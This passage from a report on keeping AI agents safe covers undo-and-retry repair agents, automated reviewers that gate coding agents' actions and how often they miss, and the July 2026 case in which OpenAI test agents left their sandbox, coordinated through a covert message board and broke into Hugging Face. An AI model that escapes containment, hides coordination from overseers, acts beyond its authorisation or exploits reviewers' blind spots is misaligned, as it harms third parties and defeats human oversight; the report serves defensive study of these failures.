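AWS also plans to limit incoming work in its network system according to the length of the queue. This suits congestive collapse better than a fixed limit does, because a system that is catching up can handle less new work than usual.

A circuit breaker stops a program from repeatedly calling a service that is failing. After five failed requests in a row, it might block all requests for 30 seconds and then let one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if it fails, the program waits again. This gives an overloaded service time to recover, though thousands of programs that resume at the same moment can overload it again. Engineers can randomize the waiting times so that the programs resume at different moments. A similar breaker could halt a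 repair agent after three failed attempts and call an engineer.

Staged rollout means making a change on a few machines first. An agent could update 10 of 1,000 servers, wait 15 minutes, update another 100, and continue only if errors stay low. A fault that shows up during the first wait would affect 1% of the servers. Staging wouldn't have prevented the race condition at AWS, because the fault was already in the software and unlucky timing triggered it.

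An automatic rollback program monitors a measure such as the error rate after each change and restores the earlier state if the measure gets worse. This works only if the earlier state still suits current conditions, which it did not when Knight's staff restored old code. AWS's slow Enactor accidentally returned a record to an earlier state, and the clean-up then deleted that state. A system that relies on rollback must never delete a version that is in use or that it may need to restore.

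### Agents that undo their own changes

Language-model agents can attempt a repair several times if they can reliably reverse the failed attempts. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *STRATUS*, for cloud services. One agent detects faults and another diagnoses them, but neither can change anything. A third makes the repairs, and a simple undo program reverses any that make matters worse.

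STRATUS measures the state of the service with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each problem counts. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite. The repair agent records the system's state and then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity afterwards is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo program goes through the list of changes, latest first, and restores each item's earlier state.

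In one example from Chen and colleagues, a faulty service has a severity of 15. The agent stops the service, installs a new version and starts three copies of it. The new version is bad, so the severity rises to 24 and then to 30. The undo program restores the old version, and the severity returns to 15. The service still has its original fault, but the agent can try something else. In another example, the severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade but ends at 11. The upgrade stays because only the final state is judged, which allows repairs that temporarily make things worse.

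The severity can therefore never end up above 15, however many attempts the agent makes, because each change either leaves it no higher than before or is undone, which returns it to its previous value. Chen and colleagues prove this assuming that undoing a change restores the system exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. To support the first assumption, STRATUS blocks commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. For the second, a lock stops STRATUS's own agents from changing the system at the same time. AWS's Enactors took turns updating each record, but not running the earlier check or the clean-up.

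The guarantee covers only the state before and after each attempt. If customers' requests fail while the severity is at 30, the undo program can't make them succeed afterwards. The score also leaves out any harm that doesn't raise an alert, break a service guarantee or make a machine unhealthy.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that creates faults in a small but working cloud service. They also tested versions without undo, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o model:

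| Agent | Faults repaired, out of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own agent | 6 (46.2%) | 223 seconds |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| STRATUS, retries with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retries helped little when changes from earlier failed attempts were still in place. With only 13 faults, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but six additional repairs is a large difference.

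The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are weaker evidence, although they look even better. STRATUS repaired 50.0% of 18 faults, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. In eight cases, however, a flaw in the test made the artificial fault disappear when STRATUS restarted the affected software. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix real faults such as a wrong setting or a defective disk.

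Several of the same researchers then built a harder benchmark with 90 problems (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026, *SREGym*). They used it to compare STRATUS with general coding agents, using models from early 2026, and ran each problem with and without noise (brief disturbances unrelated to the main fault).

| Agent and model | Repaired without noise | Repaired with noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
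| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo-and-retry for STRATUS's lead in the tests without noise, but that lead over Claude Code was only about three percentage points. Noise may have distorted STRATUS's severity score. For example, if a good repair lowers the severity from 15 to 9 while an unrelated disturbance adds 8, the total is 17 and STRATUS undoes the repair. Clark and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They found that all the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes noise. The benchmark counts successful repairs but not the damage left by failed ones, so it doesn't measure one of the main benefits of undo.

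Repairs again took longer than diagnoses. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 114 seconds to diagnose a problem and 771 seconds to repair it, counting runs that timed out as 1,800 seconds. It fixed 89.2% of the problems it had diagnosed correctly and 61.5% of those it had diagnosed wrongly. An agent can sometimes repair a fault without understanding it, by trying a common remedy and checking whether the service recovers.

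This approach worked less well on unfamiliar faults. On 13 problems of types missing from earlier benchmarks, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 59.0% without noise and 30.8% with it. Some of these problems resembled AWS's congestive collapse. In one, a service receives 3,000 requests a second and retries each failed request up to 30 times, so a brief slowdown can trigger as many as 90,000 retries a second. No agent identified both interacting causes in any problem of this type.

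Real outages can also last longer and change more than those in these tests. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark, notes that earlier benchmarks let agents repair a live system only one fault episode at a time. At AWS, restoring DynamoDB set off the failure in EC2. An agent that stopped after the first repair would have left customers with nearly 12 more hours of problems.

An agent also has to keep its notes on what it tried when it undoes its changes, or it might repeat the same failed repair. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the environment and the agent's working context to an earlier point, but keeps information from previous attempts.

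### When a rollback can't repair the harm

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counts 27 works on rollback among 435 and finds that researchers almost never measured how well agents recovered. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery, including after actions that no rollback can reverse, such as payments.

In their example, an agent renews a customer's subscription for $1,200. The payment company charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only an error and tries again, so the customer pays $2,400. Restoring the seller's database to its state before the renewal wouldn't return any money, and it could erase the records that show how much the seller owes the customer.

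The seller needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Here that is a $1,200 refund, which may take days. If the second charge overdrew the customer's account, the seller may also have to cover a bank fee. For tasks with several steps, programmers can prepare a compensating action for each step, a pattern known as a saga. If an agent reserves goods, charges a card and then can't book a delivery, it refunds the card and then releases the goods. *Always-On Agents* describes work by Chang and Geng (2025) that applies this pattern to groups of language-model agents.

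It is better to prevent the second charge. The agent can check with the payment company whether the first attempt succeeded, or it can attach an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request. If the server has already processed a request with that label, it returns the original result instead of charging again.

Sah and colleagues tested two small open models on 12 tasks in which the confirmation went missing. The agents completed 83.5% of trials when nothing went wrong, but recovered from the missing confirmation in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. When agents simply retried, they duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials. Idempotency keys reduced this only to 45.4%, because half of the tasks used servers with no protection against repeats. On the three tasks whose servers recognised the keys, agents succeeded in every trial they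 could otherwise complete, with no duplicates. Larger commercial models also did much worse after a fault than without one.

A company can make some payments easier to reverse by holding them briefly before sending them, much as STRATUS moves files instead of deleting them. Suppose a customer-service agent issues a refund every 10 seconds and the company holds each one for 10 minutes. At most about 60 refunds are waiting at any time. If a monitor stops the agent and cancels the waiting refunds within 10 minutes of the first wrong one, the company loses no money.

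Undoing an agent's action isn't enough when the agent has leaked a credential. If it publishes a key to a company's database, deleting the post won't stop someone who has already copied the key. The company has to withdraw the key, issue a new one, and search the database's logs for anything a stranger did with the old one. If engineers later restore the whole system from a backup made before they withdrew the key, the old key may start working again, and they will have to withdraw it again.

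## Approval prompts and automated reviewers in coding agents

Rolling back an agent's changes cannot make a leaked password secret again, so makers of coding agents try to stop harmful actions beforehand. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally showed an approval prompt, a message that lets the user allow or refuse an action, before running a command or changing a file. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began replacing most such prompts with an automated reviewer, a model or classifier that approves, blocks or escalates proposed actions.

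### What people do with approval prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some of the rejected plans must have been safe but not what the user wanted. Even so, people seem to give more thought to a single plan for a whole task than to many permission prompts about its steps.

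Many users have stopped answering the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff also allowed every command beginning with "python".

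Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does between starting and next stopping), and experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

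People interrupted Claude mostly for reasons that had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how many harmful actions people caught. Watching also gets harder as turns get longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen for that long.

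Anthropic later tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

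| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the inattentive tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, almost the same number as auto mode alone.

The testers also became less vigilant over a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

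Anthropic sells the product that scored higher in this comparison, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. A developer responsible for a live customer database would probably score higher than 13.6%. The experiment also didn't measure how many harmless commands each side refused, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The decline over a session is more convincing than the overall percentage, because every tester worked under the same artificial conditions.

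### When agents produce more code than colleagues can read

People also review code that an agent has already written. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague checks before they become part of the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these checks at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

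The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
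| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If these shares apply to the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with human comments rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden decline, but note that the measures miss outages, undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. Automated review may have caught problems that people no longer checked for, or the consequences may take longer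 to appear.

AI review doesn't necessarily make the workload manageable either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers who review a lot of code. The interviewed developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. In the survey, developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up. Each review may also take more work when the code is AI-generated. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

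*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise agents gradually get worse at it. The paper builds on what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system handles more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about its current state, yet still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. The paper adds that the user of a coding agent has to both get the task done and check that it is safe, and each refusal slows down the task.

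Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research and has no experiment of its own. Anthropic's test supports their claim about fatigue, since people missed more after answering many prompts. But each person did only one session, so the test doesn't show whether months of supervising agents erode a programmer's skill. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and slow them down at important decisions. These measures should help where there are few decisions, but rotation doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

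### How Claude Code's reviewer works

In auto mode, a proposed action goes through up to five steps, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule written by the user. Auto mode ignores the very broad rules, such as those that allow any Python program.
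2. Changes to files inside the project's folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that answers only whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
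5. If the second answer is also yes, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

For example, a user at Anthropic asked Claude to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on the company's shared computers. Claude found a job with a similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the user never named that job, which might have belonged to a colleague.

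The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its searches. Anthropic removes the explanations because a language model can produce a persuasive reason for a bad action. It removes the results because a webpage or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called prompt injection. A separate program scans incoming text for such instructions and adds a warning for the agent. Without the search results, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

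When one agent passes work to another, the second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so they look like a user's orders even if the first agent invented them. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions before the results go back.

The two-stage design in steps 3 and 4 saves time and computation. Suppose the quick answer takes one second and the written reasoning takes another ten. The quick stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, so the average check of a harmless action would take 1 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.85 seconds, compared with 11 if every action went through both stages. The second stage can also reuse most of the first stage's processing of the input.

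Those times are assumptions, because Anthropic has published no measured delay. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the check might have a small effect on computing, cost and delay. In August 2026 Anthropic described the overhead as a small number of extra tokens per action and stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for it, though Anthropic still has to pay for the computing. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another setting, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. Runs without a person at the keyboard start in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

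### How often it makes mistakes

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real cases in which Claude had been overeager, meaning it had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
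| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The written reasoning reduces false alarms about twentyfold but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

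In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a pull request, and Claude might then overwrite part of the project's shared history, which the request doesn't clearly cover. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

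*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the 128 scenarios led to 253 actions, which another Claude model labelled as dangerous or harmless, with some checking by people. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (19.8%).

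Of the 253 actions, 160 reached the classifier, and BestHub's rates for those imply that it missed 64 dangerous ones. The other 51 misses never reached it, because auto mode allows changes to project files without a check. Version control may let someone reverse such a change, but only if they notice it before it has done harm elsewhere.

Anthropic's 17% comes from ordinary work and includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, while the independent test's 81% comes from deliberately ambiguous cases. A company should expect results closer to 81% if its staff give vague instructions about shared systems than if they name the exact file or server.

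Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether the destination of an upload is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after this change, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

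### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies mainly on a sandbox for protection. The sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent can change only certain files and normally can't use the network. Actions inside it need no approval. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to approve it in place of the user. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for this feature, states that this changes who reviews a request but does not extend the agent's permissions.

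Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval it would have stopped 720 times, 240 times as often. OpenAI puts the usual reduction in stops at about 200-fold.

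OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the results of the agent's commands and the messages the agent showed the user, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. In the example of the cancelled job, it could check who owned the job. But the extra text may include an attacker's instructions, and Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received such text.

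After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees can approve one exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks that retry too, and can still refuse if the company's policy doesn't let users override the denial.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three categories, such as stealing passwords. The prompt-injection rate fell to 90.2% when the test included other categories, such as deleting data, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This figure measures how rarely it blocks actions that users accept, but users' approvals are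 a poor standard of safety if people approve nearly everything.

Anthropic commissioned the only direct comparison of the two products from a company called Trajectory Labs. Prompt injections succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against an OpenAI model with Auto-review and in none of 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode contributed little to the Claude results, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it. Auto-review had a larger effect, reducing the success rate against OpenAI's model from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results.

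Trębacz and colleagues don't treat Auto-review as a security guarantee, and they want companies to use it together with other monitors. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands. It also examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would miss harm done within the sandbox. An agent that hid its intentions could also make a request look harmless.

### How many reviewers the example fleet needs

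If a person needs 20 seconds to judge each action, reviewing the example fleet's 3,000 actions a second would take 60,000 people working at once (3,000 × 20). To cover all shifts, weekends and holidays, the company would have to employ several times as many.

In OpenAI's example, the sandbox and the automated reviewer each reduce the number of actions people must review. If the same proportions applied to the example fleet, 216 actions a second would leave the sandbox, and reviewing them by hand would take 4,320 people. With Auto-review, fewer than one request a second would reach a person, so 18 people could handle them.

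Having people check only the actions that an automatic filter flags also reduces the number of checks, but the remaining work is dull and difficult. A filter with a 0.1% false positive rate would produce 259,200 false alerts a day across the fleet, which would occupy 60 people at any moment if each alert took 20 seconds to check. If one in ten million actions is harmful, the fleet takes about 26 harmful actions a day. A filter that catches 80% of them adds 21 real alerts, so only about one alert in 12,500 is real.

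In an eight-hour shift without a break, a reviewer would clear 1,440 alerts, and on average would see a real one about every nine shifts. If reviewers noticed only 5% of the real ones, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, the 60 people together would stop about one of the 26 harmful actions a day. The filter could stop all 21 that it flagged if it refused every action it flagged and let the agents look for another way. If each false alarm wasted one action, the fleet would lose 0.1% of its work.

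The share of real alerts depends on three numbers:

real alerts ÷ false alerts ≈ share of actions that are harmful × catch rate ÷ false positive rate

Here that is 0.0000001 × 0.8 ÷ 0.001 = 0.00008, or one in 12,500. The table shows how different filters would change the result, using Anthropic's published error rates in the first row:

| False positive rate | Harmful actions caught | False alerts a day | People needed at any moment | Share of alerts that are real |
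|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 83% | 1,036,800 | 240 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 259,200 | 60 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 259,200 | 60 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 0.01% | 80% | 25,920 | 6 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 0.001% | 80% | 2,592 | Fewer than 1 | 1 in 126 |

Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% stops about four more harmful actions a day but hardly affects the reviewers' work. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth reduces their work by the same proportion. According to ZenML's *deploying agentic code review at scale with gpt 5 codex* (2025), OpenAI similarly favoured fewer false alarms over finding every problem in a separate tool that comments on finished code, so that developers would keep trusting it. At OpenAI, code authors made changes in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments.

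Very low false positive rates are possible. Anthropic's internal check blocked only about one decision in 47,000, so its false positive rate can't have been much above 0.002%, but its miss rate is unknown.

The other way to make alerts more useful is to filter only the actions that are more likely to cause harm. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic classed 0.8% of actions by agents using its public API, which connects customers' software to Claude, as apparently irreversible. In the example fleet, that would be about 2.07 million actions a day. Suppose they include all 26 harmful actions. A filter with a 0.1% false positive rate and an 80% catch rate would then produce about 2,070 false alerts and 21 real ones a day. About one alert in 100 would be real, and one person could review them all. In practice, some harmful actions would fall outside this group, such as introducing a security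 flaw into a file the agent was allowed to edit, so the company would still need after-the-fact monitors for the actions the filter doesn't cover.

### Which actions should wait for a person

Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree that people should set the limits and deal with exceptions. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve more. For instance, if agents often need a folder for temporary files, someone can allow access to that folder once instead of having the reviewer approve each use thousands of times.

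Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, propose extending automated review to everything a company's AI systems do. Software would allow, change or refuse each action in under a tenth of a second, and pass only ambiguous cases to a person. They point to attackers who have moved from one computer to another in 27 seconds, too fast for a person to read an alert and withdraw access. Their design is untested. Fixed limits on payments or deletions could be applied within a tenth of a second, but a model that reasons in writing would probably take longer.

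Mitchell and colleagues' argument is a serious objection to this division of work, because the exceptions are the hardest cases and they go to people who haven't been following what the agent was doing. A company can partly make up for this by improving the question. A raw deletion command is hard to judge in 20 seconds, but the decision is much easier if the message states that the database is called "orders", holds 2 million records and received a new one four seconds ago. The company can also occasionally add a harmless test request that looks obviously dangerous to the queue, as in Anthropic's experiment, to check whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Citigroup never collected this kind of evidence about its warning window.

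There is less agreement about whether a person should review every irreversible action. In the example fleet, reviewing 24 irreversible actions a second would keep 480 people busy. Most of the actions would be trivial, and the reviewers would soon approve them by habit. As with records, a company could set thresholds based on an action's stakes and size, and have people review only the actions that exceed them. If one irreversible action in 100 did, five people could handle the reviews.

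OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a reviewer that can allow a high-risk action without asking again if the user has given enough authorisation. This works if the user named the exact database to delete, but Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes when deciding whether a vague request counted as permission. For the most damaging actions, a fresh approval seems worth the delay. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its auto mode refuses certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

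An agent can do other work while it waits for approval. Suppose a task takes 60 actions at 10 seconds each, or 10 minutes. After 20 actions the agent needs approval to delete a database, and the person takes five minutes to answer. If the agent stops, the task takes 15 minutes. If 25 of the remaining actions don't depend on the deletion, the agent can do those first, which takes 250 seconds. It then waits only 50 seconds, and the task takes 10 minutes and 50 seconds.

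Claude Code and Codex can refuse an action and let the agent look for an alternative. Another method is to stage the agent's changes, keeping them separate from the real files until someone accepts them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several approval systems, including one called YoloFS that blocks nothing. After every command, YoloFS shows the agent a summary of what changed and gives it commands to reverse the changes. At the end, the user makes one decision about the staged result instead of many small approvals, which is closer to judging a plan than to answering prompts. Staging can't hold back an email or a payment, because those take effect outside the files.

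With both methods, an agent can act on a check that is out of date, which also caused the AWS outage. For example, a person might approve the deletion of an unused database at 2:00 p.m., and another team might start storing orders in it at 2:03. If the agent deletes it at 2:05, it deletes a database that is now in use. The software should record what the person saw, compare it with the current state immediately before the action, and ask again if anything important has changed.

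## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, as its monitors saw it

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, uses 898 tasks to measure how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, far too many for people to watch. But its monitors had raised an alert about an earlier run of the same test two weeks before the break-in.

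### Warnings at OpenAI before the break-in

Agents in OpenAI's research environment installed software from a shared package store, an internal server that supplies programs. In May some agents began leaving notes there for other agents, which turned the store into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one internal team saw an agent using the board around 26 May and also saw forbidden internet access.

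On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to act like hackers, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. But pausing an internal test, unlike disconnecting Knight's router, would only have wasted some computing time and delayed the test.

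The agents had gained administrator access to the package store the evening before the alert and kept using it for more than a week. Late on 4 July, their heavy traffic made the store fail. OpenAI's monitors raised another alert on 5 July, and this time responders found an administrator account that the agents had created. The responders took the store offline, saved its contents for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after the responders opened a security incident.

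The repair closed the flaws that the agents had used, but it didn't deal with the message board. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen agents exchanging messages, but in early July the leaders of detection and incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. They therefore had a compromised server to repair but lacked the evidence that many agents were working together.

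OpenAI told Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) that rebuilding the store erased the old messages. But OpenAI had trained its internal research model while the board existed, and some of that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Rebuilding the store couldn't undo that training, which OpenAI thinks probably made the agents more likely to set up a board again.

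OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, and had a new message board that afternoon. OpenAI lists no further alert from its own monitors until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

The company did record the agents' reasoning, which often described openly what they were doing. But its program for monitoring such text had concentrated on agents that write code for its staff, rather than on research runs. The tasks that agents discussed on the board offered a simpler clue. OpenAI later found that 93% of them were among the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on a task that may be impossible deserve closer monitoring than agents making steady progress.

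### How Hugging Face detected the attack

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face collects security telemetry, meaning records of events such as logins, network connections and programs starting. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts likely threats in these records from the many harmless anomalies. Hugging Face discovered the break-in when the system connected several events that had seemed minor on their own.

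For example, a server might read an unusual file, an account might log in from a new address, and someone might create a new administrator. Each event has many innocent explanations. If all three involve the same server within an hour, a person should investigate immediately.

The alerts seem to have been correlated late. Several security tools produced signals, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later report by the IT company noze. But the alerts were not rated severe enough, and nothing connected them while the attack was developing. This fits Hugging Face's first account if the triage system connected them only after the agents had gained wide access. Neither account gives the time of the decisive alert.

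Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday, 13 July. The last action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC, almost 58 hours after the first data leak. The company also closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Later it changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests the weekend slowed its response, though the company doesn't say so directly.

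OpenAI's alerts also came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June and Sundays 5 and 19 July. Three alerts are too few to establish a pattern, but agents keep working at weekends, so if people respond only during office hours, the agents go unsupervised for two days.

The largest drop in the agents' activity came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of them stopped at the same moment, including several that had been coordinating the others. Hugging Face's lockout didn't cause this drop. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. Without that stop, Hugging Face would probably have faced far more activity on the second and third days. The remaining agents still copied four private code repositories early on 13 July.

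The agents had enough access to do much more damage than they did. Hugging Face found that they had read five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and no other customer content except some records of search queries. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates a change without making it.

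### Reading 17,000 events in hours

To repair the damage, Hugging Face had to find out which machines the agents had reached and which credentials they had taken. It retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used as a base, then matched them with records from its own systems, much as a trading firm reconciles its log with an exchange's.

The logs contained more than 17,000 events. At 10 seconds each, one person would need about 47 hours just to read them, and many took much longer to understand. According to noze, a simple scan found only a quarter of the exposed credentials because the agents had encoded much of their data. If Hugging Face had relied on that scan, it might have left most of the stolen credentials active. The logs also contained misleading material, including what SANS, a security training organisation, describes as benchmark code that resembled malicious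 software.

Hugging Face used language-model agents to decode the records, build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates this took hours instead of days. The company has not published an error rate, but it could check some results against its own systems, for example by testing whether a listed credential was real.

Hugging Face's first attempt failed because commercial AI providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which had to include real attack commands and harmful code. The filters could recognise dangerous material but couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. According to noze, the models that refused included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

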